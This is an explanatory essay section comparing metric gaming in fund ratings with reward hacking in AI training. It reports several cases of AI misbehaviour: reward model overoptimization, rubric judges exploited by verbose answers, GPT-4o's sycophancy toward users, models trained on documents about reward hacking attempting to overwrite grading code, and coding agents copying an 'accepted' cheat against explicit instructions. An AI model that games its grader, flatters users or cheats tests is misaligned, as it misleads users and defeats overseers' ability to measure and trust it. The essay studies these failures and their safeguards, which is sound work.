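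Most later work builds on the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against the small models and scored the results with the large one. In this setup, the large model's score is the target and a small model's score is the proxy.

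They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new model's answers have moved from those of the starting model:

$$KL = E_{\text{new}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

Here π is the probability that a model gives answer y, and the average is over the new model's answers. If the two models behave identically, the KL is zero. With d as the square root of the KL, the true score followed

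$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement. Both can depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

For best-of-N selection, the KL is log N − (N − 1)/N, which makes it easy to work through an example. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. (Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line with d, though not exactly.)

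| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 43 nearly doubles the proxy score but loses about four-fifths of the gain in the true score. Someone who saw only the proxy scores would have no reason to stop adding answers.

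The constants in the table are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the formula. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the true score also rises and then falls, but the decline is slower. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true score peaks when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. Values of d aren't comparable between the two formulas, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point for the same improvement.

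### Why the true score falls

Luck explains part of the gap, as it does for highly rated funds. The highest-scoring answer probably benefited from an error in its favor. But if quality and error both follow a bell curve, luck alone can't make the true score fall. It only makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Suppose every answer in its training data had fewer than 300 words, and the longer of two answers was usually better. The reward model could learn that length is good and keep rewarding extra length even at 3,000 words. Optimization then pushes the language model towards very long answers, where extra length no longer makes an answer better.

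More data and larger reward models helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A KL penalty during training, which is a common precaution, had no measurable benefit over stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the settings they used.

Another remedy is to collect fresh judgments during training and build a new reward model from them. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, their formula predicts an extra true score of βd log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise reports that retraining slows the problem but helps less with each round.

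People sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward answers for looking right. These experiments leave out that source of error because they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its judgments as correct by definition.

### What later research confirmed or revised

Some methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained this way also improve and then get worse as they move away from the starting model, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits this pattern well.

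True quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that such results depend on conditions. Quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The harm depends on whether the reward model's errors favor the answers that optimization finds. A reward model that scored every answer exactly 5 points too high would still rank them correctly, so choosing by its scores would do no harm.

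Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the original work, which had no clear rule for how much preference data helps. They repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, using requests from Arena users. Their theory says that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the amount of KL the developer allows. If K is the smaller of the two, more optimization can still help. Once K exceeds log M, the data are the limit, and further optimization risks chasing the reward model's errors. In this simplified form, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

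The results fit the rule closely, with an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A formula using log M without the square root had an R² of 0.990, too close to show which is better for that model. The square-root formula fit better for the larger reward models. Under either formula, returns to extra data diminish quickly. As in 2022, a large reward model supplied the "true" scores, so nobody yet knows how well the rule holds for human judgments.

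### When the judge works from a checklist

Many developers now use an AI judge to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each request. For a medical question, an answer might earn points for naming a likely cause and advising the patient to see a doctor. A rubric looks harder to game than a reward model's single score, because anyone can read what earns points.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical and science questions. They trained a small language model against either a weak AI judge or a stronger one. A panel of three leading models not used in the training then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

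With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had newly earned credit for. On medical questions, every member of the panel rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, showed a similar pattern. The model trained under the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained under the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

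The stronger judge may not have solved as much of the problem as that result suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of medical requests when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when it did not.

| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Change after training with the stronger judge |
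|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, and less than 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model therefore raised its score by saying more, and its answers also contained more false claims. HealthBench puts 76% of its weight on inclusion too, so we can't tell from the rising score there whether the answers improved.

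The panel consisted of AI models, which may share blind spots, and the researchers trained only one model in each setup. But other work has found the same thing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics wrote four times as much as before. Two AI judges that were not given the rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. For dialogue and writing, however, both judges preferred the trained model, and for science they disagreed. So rubric training can produce real improvements, depending on the task and on what the rubric leaves out.

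The decline can also come early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a reward that rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45. Over the same steps, its correct answers on an 84-question test fell from 42 to 28. On a larger test, the trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

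### Simple mistakes that AI judges make

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases of undeserved credit by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit though the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

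The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The language model could keep gaining points from the same ordinary mistakes without discovering a clever trick.

When nobody knows all of an AI judge's flaws, it's hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in an AI judge so that researchers can see when a model begins to exploit them.

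Developers can't do that with a judge they rely on, but they can compare it with a better one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading each answer twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge is always a little more generous, the gap between their scores stays constant, so the warning sign is a gap that widens during training.

Because a second judge costs money, Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that doesn't need one. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without it. In all four main runs, this likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the last step. A developer could use the check to decide when to stop training, but not to find out whether the rubric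 itself rewards the wrong things.

### Does a high public rank make a reward model useful?

Reward models have public rankings of their own. RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released in 2025, contains 1,865 requests. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The topics include mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. One section uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and the right answers about equally.

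The RewardBench 2 ranking is a good guide for best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The models ranged from poor to excellent, so the correlation is less useful for choosing among the top two or three.

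The ranking is a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, low-scoring reward models produced worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Whether the reward model and the language model had the same origins mattered more. A highly ranked reward model built from a different starting model often gave little or no improvement. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different kinds of requests than those used in the reinforcement learning runs. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a top reward model to their own language model instead of downloading that reward model.

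The first RewardBench may have had a worse problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, a higher score on it went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models they had trained themselves scored consistently on the old and new tests, while other developers' models scored less consistently. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first test. That is possible, but Malik and colleagues' own models were also more alike, which by itself would make their scores more consistent.

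### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

The best-known failure of this kind involved signals that OpenAI had never published. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

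OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. This change and others had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

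OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. Its standard tests didn't measure flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the metrics and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will look better in a trial that counts those ratings. A held-out evaluation, a test kept away from the optimizer, needs to measure something the training signal could have measured incorrectly. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over bad behavior even when the trial results looked good.

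### What if the model knows how it is scored?

Nothing suggests that the model in the GPT-4o case understood its reward. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI, and they can reason about how someone will grade their work. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether training on such text changes a model's behavior. Reward hacking is the usual AI term for gaming a reward.

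One large set of fictional documents described Claude, Anthropic's model, as inclined to game its rewards, and another said it never did so. Neither set showed examples of the behavior. After further training on the first set, the largest model gamed 9.1% of the test tasks, up from 4.7%. Training on the second set lowered the rate to 3.5%. A smaller Claude model responded similarly, but two of the other models each did not respond to one of the sets.

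Realistic further training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, including attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's work, but some weaker effects remained. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than training data would ordinarily contain. The documents described how Claude behaves but gave no details of any scoring rule, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do after training on text about its actual reward model.

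A model can also be shown its score while it works. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a displayed score over its real task, even in areas where it had no such training. A model may need a certain level of ability before it can deliberately exploit its grader. In the coding tasks studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible gaming appeared only in models that could predict what the grader would accept.

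### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a model's behavior can change when it learns what a grader accepts. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

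When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% cheated. When all their teammates' visible work was honest, only 4% cheated. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models followed the same pattern to varying degrees, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Seeing the cheat seems to have both given agents permission and shown them how to do it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

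Vaid also tested the effect of telling agents about the scoring rule. When agents working alone read one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, though they had seen no other agent cheat. Among agents who didn't read the sentence, 4 out of 68 cheated. Those agents also believed they were part of a team, so the sentence may not explain the whole difference.

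A different experiment varied only whether the sentence was included. All the agents saw the same accepted cheat, and 81 of 84 copied it with the sentence, compared with 68 of 84 without it. The effect was smaller here, probably because the label on the cheat already contained most of the same information.

### Has anyone tested publication itself?

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of releasing a reward model. Vaid's agents learned one fact about an automated test, and their underlying models didn't change during the experiment. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and its training data, but not who could inspect it. Malik and colleagues compared many reward models, but that comparison can't show how developers would have behaved if those models had stayed private.

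A direct test would give two groups of developers the same language model and the same reward model. Both groups could train on the reward model's scores, but only one could examine the reward model itself. People who had no part in the training would then judge the answers. If the group with full access got higher scores but worse answers than the other group, publication would be the likely cause. Publication would have helped if that group instead noticed that the reward model overrates long answers and corrected for it.

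Publishing the reward model could well make little difference to a company that trains on millions of its scores, since that training would probably expose the model's main flaws anyway. Publication should matter more to developers who would otherwise get only a few scores, such as contestants with a limited number of entries, because they could download the model and score as many outputs as they like.

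## Which lessons carry over from funds to AI training, and which do not?

The lessons about selection carry over best. When someone picks the highest-scoring of many attempts, part of that score is luck, whether the attempts are funds or answers from a language model. The lessons about deterrence carry over only in part, because a law can deter a fund manager or an AI developer but not a training process. Among the proposed safeguards, checking results on new evidence has the most support.

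### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms that Goodhart's law covers into four kinds, which often occur together.

| Kind | How the proxy fails | Example from funds |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing luck or measurement error | A company runs very different funds until one does well by chance |
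| Extremal | Optimization reaches a range where the old link between proxy and target no longer holds | Steady returns usually suggest low risk, but extremely steady hedge fund returns suggest misreporting |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy changes its link to the target | Before 2002, investors who followed the stars pushed up the prices behind the stars |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | Managers move their funds into categories with weaker rivals |

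*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team chosen by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates usually won't be the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid this kind, because every imperfect measure contains some error. The causal kind can occur even if nobody cheats or misunderstands anything. Someone who puts windmills wherever the wind is strong may build so many that the wind slows down.

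The harm from optimizing a score depends on how large the score's errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the score further doesn't improve the target, from a strong form, in which it makes the target worse. They prove that the strong form is more likely when the gap between score and target has a long tail, meaning that very large errors aren't especially rare. Such errors seem more likely in AI training than in a fund's record, because a language model can write answers unlike any that the reward model learned from.

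In 2022 Gao and colleagues didn't expect their experiments to capture adversarial effects, because the models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might fail once models could do so. Vaid's coding agents copied cheats they had seen accepted, which suggests that this warning now matters.

### Publishing a rule to people who can respond

Strategic classification is the study of how to sort people who know the sorting rule and can change what the rule measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school chose students by the number of books in their homes, parents could buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

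Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 150 books. A place is worth $1,000 to any family, and a book costs $10. If the school publishes a cut-off of 150, every family with more than 50 books will buy enough to get in. If it publishes a cut-off of 250, only families that already own more than 150 will buy the rest. The school then admits the children it wanted, but a family with 160 books has to buy 90 that it doesn't need.

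Kim found inflated month-end returns among funds close enough to a cut-off for a small increase to change their rating, which fits this model. But Morningstar can't use the school's solution, because it gives each rating to a fixed percentage of funds, so the cut-off scores rise only if the funds' own scores do.

The solution also requires the school to know how much effort gaming takes. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for cases where that effort follows a simple formula, and on data about spam reviews their method beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of the effort were rough. In general, finding the best rule is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result, showing that it is also hard to find a rule that is only better than all similar ones. In AI training, nobody has a list of the ways a model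 could exploit a reward model, let alone estimates of how difficult each one is.

Charles Goodhart returned to the subject almost fifty years after the original remark. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who learns a scoring formula from honest data and then publishes it. The formula multiplies each input by a weight, β, and adds up the results. If changing an input by an amount a costs ca²/2, people will inflate each input, and the total score, by

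$$a_j = \frac{\beta_j}{c}, \qquad \text{bias} = \sum_j \frac{\beta_j^2}{c}$$

Halving every weight therefore cuts the bias to a quarter. Statisticians already use penalized regression, which keeps weights small so that a formula doesn't fit the noise in its data. One common version, ridge regression, limits the sum of the squared weights, the same sum that determines the bias here.

The statistician can also remove the bias directly. If everyone inflates their inputs by the same amount, subtracting a constant from every score makes the predictions accurate again. If the effort needed to manipulate an input depends on the percentage change, the statistician lowers the weights instead. Either way, people still have to manipulate their data, because anyone who reported honestly would now get too low a score. Everyone therefore spends effort on manipulation without gaining from it.

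The race for sustainability globes in 2016 was similarly wasteful, since managers gave up returns and often got no extra globe.

Averaging several formulas reduces the waste from manipulation. Suppose one formula gives weights of 2 and 0 to two inputs, another gives 0 and 2, and c is 1. Manipulation costs each person 2 under either formula but 1 under their average. An AI developer could likewise average reward models that rely on different features. This is only an analogy, because Hennessy and Goodhart studied simple formulas and people whose costs are known and equal. If some people are better at gaming than others, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, subtracting a constant no longer corrects for manipulation.

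### When a prediction changes the outcome

A traffic app that reports an empty road will soon fill it with cars. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount in a survey of the field. They measure a model's error on the data that exist after people have responded to it:

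$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

Here θ is the model's settings, D(θ) is the data that result from using the model, and Risk is the model's average error on those data. A model can lower this error by learning, which means predicting the present world better, or by steering, which means changing the world to make it easier to predict.

The old star ratings did some steering, through the price loop that the 2002 reform ended.

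Repeated retraining can reach a stable prediction if people respond weakly enough to each prediction. Suppose a fund's return will be 2% plus half the return that a popular rating predicts. A rater who starts at zero and updates after each result will predict 2%, then 3%, then 3.5%, and will approach 4%, the prediction that comes true when published. If each extra point of predicted return raised the actual return by 1.5 points, the predictions would never settle.

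A prediction that comes true may still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a well-calibrated predictor can have the largest error of any available predictor. For example, a lender's forecast of a 50% chance of default might lead to loan terms that make default exactly that likely. The forecast would be calibrated, but a different forecast might have led to terms under which nearly everyone repaid.

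### Many more attempts, but faster checks

A company that incubates funds might start ten of them, while Gao and colleagues used reward models to select from as many as 60,000 answers. If errors follow a bell curve, the luckiest of ten attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4.25 for the luckiest of 60,000. A larger search is also more likely to find rare flaws in the scoring. If one output in 10,000 exploits such a flaw, the chance of finding one rises from 0.1% with ten attempts to more than 99% with 60,000.

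Reinforcement learning then makes the successful outputs more common, so gaming is more likely in training than in fund management. The over-optimization experiments directly support this.

But developers can also check for gaming much faster. They can save copies of a model throughout training, test each one and go back to the best, while a fund company can't go back and manage the last three years differently. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a weak judge, for example, a developer running a separate test could have kept the best version.

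### Can everyone's score improve?

Only a tenth of the funds in a category can have five stars, however good they all become. AI models can all get better at mathematics, and a reward model can give any number of answers a high score. This should make developers less tempted to game a score, since they can raise it by building a better model.

Gains on the original ImageNet photos carried over to new photos, whereas few top-rated funds repeat their results. This is indirect evidence that high ImageNet scores reflected lasting quality far more than fund ratings do.

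Public rankings do limit the number of top places, since only one model can be first on the Arena. But gaming doesn't require such a limit. In the reward-model experiments, language models learned to exploit the scoring without having to outrank anyone.

### Does the truth eventually come out?

Investors eventually learn what a fund earned, but separating skill from luck takes a long time. Suppose a manager's skill adds 1 percentage point a year over an index, and luck moves the yearly result by a standard deviation of 5 points. The average return over the index would take about 100 years to reach two standard errors above zero.

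An AI developer can give a model 10,000 questions in a day. If it gets 80% right, the standard error is only 0.4 percentage points. But the questions may not measure what users need. Developers can check a proof or a sum, but they have no answer key for good medical advice. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of AI judges reached opposite verdicts with and without the scoring rubric.

Gaming is therefore more likely to go unnoticed on open-ended tasks. Checkable tasks aren't safe either, because Vaid's agents cheated on an automatic test.

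### Does regulation reduce misreporting?

Hedge funds, private funds for institutions and wealthy investors, are a useful test because the rules for them changed three times. In December 2004 the SEC required most of them to register, a court struck down the rule in June 2006, and new rules under the Dodd-Frank Act restored the requirement in 2011. Honigsberg (2019), in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, counted two warning signs in the funds' reported returns: too few small losses compared with small gains, and unusually high returns in December, when managers often work out their yearly pay.

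| Average number of warning signs per fund | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 rule, newly registered funds | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 2004 rule, funds already registered | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 2011 rule, newly registered funds | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 2011 rule, funds already registered | 0.32 | 0.36 |

After adjusting for other differences, Honigsberg estimates that newly registered funds had 0.21 to 0.35 fewer warning signs than expected. In 2004, this relative improvement came more from a rise in warning signs among already registered funds than from a fall among the new ones. Foreign funds outside the US rules followed the same trend as the already registered funds, which suggests that market conditions caused the rise. The 2011 result is easier to interpret because nearly all of the change came from the newly registered funds.

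*Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2013) found that misreporting rose again among funds that left the register after the court's decision. Those funds chose to leave, so the rise may partly reflect the kind of funds they were. SEC inspectors also had a real chance of catching fraud. In the year after the 2004 rule, they examined 321 hedge fund advisers and found 23 cases.

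Disclosure helped even without inspections. After 2011, some funds only had to publish facts about how they were run, including whether they had an auditor, and their misreporting fell too. Many newly registered funds hired or changed auditors, and those that did improved more on average.

AI developers mostly follow voluntary standards when they report test scores. The hedge fund results suggest that voluntary standards make misreporting more likely, but no one seems to have measured this effect among AI developers.

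### Gaming without intent

A fund manager has to notice a loophole, decide that using it is worth the risk and then act, but a model can learn to exploit one in training without any of these steps. Mahmoud and colleagues' model kept gaining from a judge's ordinary mistakes simply because training reinforced whatever the judge rewarded. Gaming is therefore more likely in training than in funds, and the threat of punishment doesn't stop it unless the developer changes the training.

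The contrast with funds is only partial, because incubation can also produce a misleading record when every manager has been honest. Intent also helps people avoid detection. *Portfolio pumping in mutual fund families* (Wang, 2024) describes fund companies that shifted pumping to less closely watched funds.

Some AI agents now respond to information about enforcement, as people do. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that theories of gaming should include the risk of an audit. In Vaid's experiments, news of an audit reduced copying, but most agents still cheated.

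### Registering attempts before scoring them

If an incubated fund registers early, its returns stay in public filings even if it fails. An AI developer could similarly list every variant, and the test each will take, before seeing any scores. Nobody could list millions of training updates, but a developer could register each training run and the rule for choosing the final version. The best score would still partly reflect luck, but readers would know how many attempts there were and could allow for it.

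The closest trial comes from scientific research that uses AI models to analyze data, where researchers can keep rewording a model's instructions until it gives the result they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers publish the whole procedure first and then run it on the next suitable model to come out. Because that model doesn't exist yet when they publish, they can't tune the procedure to it.

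Thomas and colleagues tried 11 procedures on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020. In the other, they judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories. Of the procedures that produced a false result with one model, 73.9% on the first task and 72.7% on the second did not produce one with the next model. In the part of the study that Thomas and colleagues had registered themselves, six out of seven did not.

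The calorie result is weaker than it looks because a procedure counted as successful if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 cases, which coin tosses would do 31% of the time. About 69% of the false results would therefore disappear by chance alone. The protocol should block lucky results too, but this task provides little evidence about whether deliberate tricks carry over to a new model.

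Registration takes work, and *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of AI rankings with its rules fixed in advance, logged 147 amendments to its plan and had to halt four faulty launches. Registration can also reveal a developer's plans to its rivals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, addresses this by letting developers register with a trusted third party how they will interpret a result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists another protocol for AI evaluations, PREP-Eval (2025). None of this work measures whether registration reduces gaming on a leaderboard.

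### Keeping withdrawn entries on record

Finance researchers add closed funds back to their data because counting only the survivors overstates performance. The equivalent for AI would be a public list of every variant a developer tested, including those it withdrew. The Arena lists retired models but doesn't publish the scores of all private variants.

Full publication could reveal unreleased products and discourage developers from trying unusual ideas. A narrower rule would require developers to disclose only the number of variants and the spread of their scores. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 near-identical variants, each with 1,000 votes, could subtract about 22 points from its score for luck.

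No published trial has tested this on an AI leaderboard. The argument relies on arithmetic and on evidence from funds, including Honigsberg's finding that disclosure alone improved reporting.

### Fixing the comparison group

A fund can make its past performance look better by switching its benchmark to an index with lower past returns. In *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, Mullally and Rossi suggest that regulators require funds to compare each past return with the index they named at the time. Funds could still choose a new index for future returns.

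An AI developer can do something similar by comparing its model with an old rival, or by giving the rival worse instructions. To prevent this, the developer could name the rival models, their versions and the test settings in advance. The list would soon be out of date, so it would need a rule for adding new models. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* shows that evaluators can set such rules before running a test, but only the analogy with funds suggests that doing so would reduce gaming.

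### Showing uncertainty instead of cut-offs

Kim attributes month-end price inflation to the sharp steps between star ratings. A ranking could avoid these steps by showing each score as a range and declaring a tie when the ranges overlap too much. The Arena now shows a range of possible ranks, and *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* declares ties instead of forcing an order.

People may ignore the extra detail, as investors ignored the exact percentiles beside Morningstar's globes. Morningstar later added a buffer around the globe cut-offs, but the globes had already stopped attracting money, so we can't tell from it whether buffers reduce gaming.

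Removing cut-offs may also lead more people to game the score. In the school example, only families near the cut-off buy books, but under Hennessy and Goodhart's smooth formula everyone inflates their data a little. Reward models already give smooth scores, and training exploits them anyway. Removing cut-offs may therefore help with leaderboards, but it is unlikely to help much with training.

### Checking with a held-out evaluation

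A fund's returns after it opens to the public are a natural held-out evaluation, because the company couldn't see them when it chose which fund to open. Evans used them to show that the advantage of incubated funds disappears once they open. In AI, the equivalent is a test or a group of judges that has no part in training.

Held-out evaluation is the safeguard with the best direct evidence. Separate judges detected the decline in quality in the reward-model and rubric experiments, and hidden test data showed that most Kaggle contestants hadn't overfitted much. A held-out evaluation can therefore detect gaming, but it prevents gaming only if the developer is willing to stop training or discard a model when the results are bad.

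The evaluation has to come from outside the feedback loop. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can look like the best choice on data that its own use has produced, even if a different model would do better overall. They compare this to an echo chamber. A chatbot that has led its users to expect flattery may get good ratings from them.

Good held-out evaluations are expensive, especially if experts have to judge long answers, and they become less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer uses the results to choose between models, the choice favors whatever that test happens to reward. The Ladder slows this down by revealing less about the results. A developer can also use one test to decide when to stop training and save another for a single final check, but will then need a new test for the next model.
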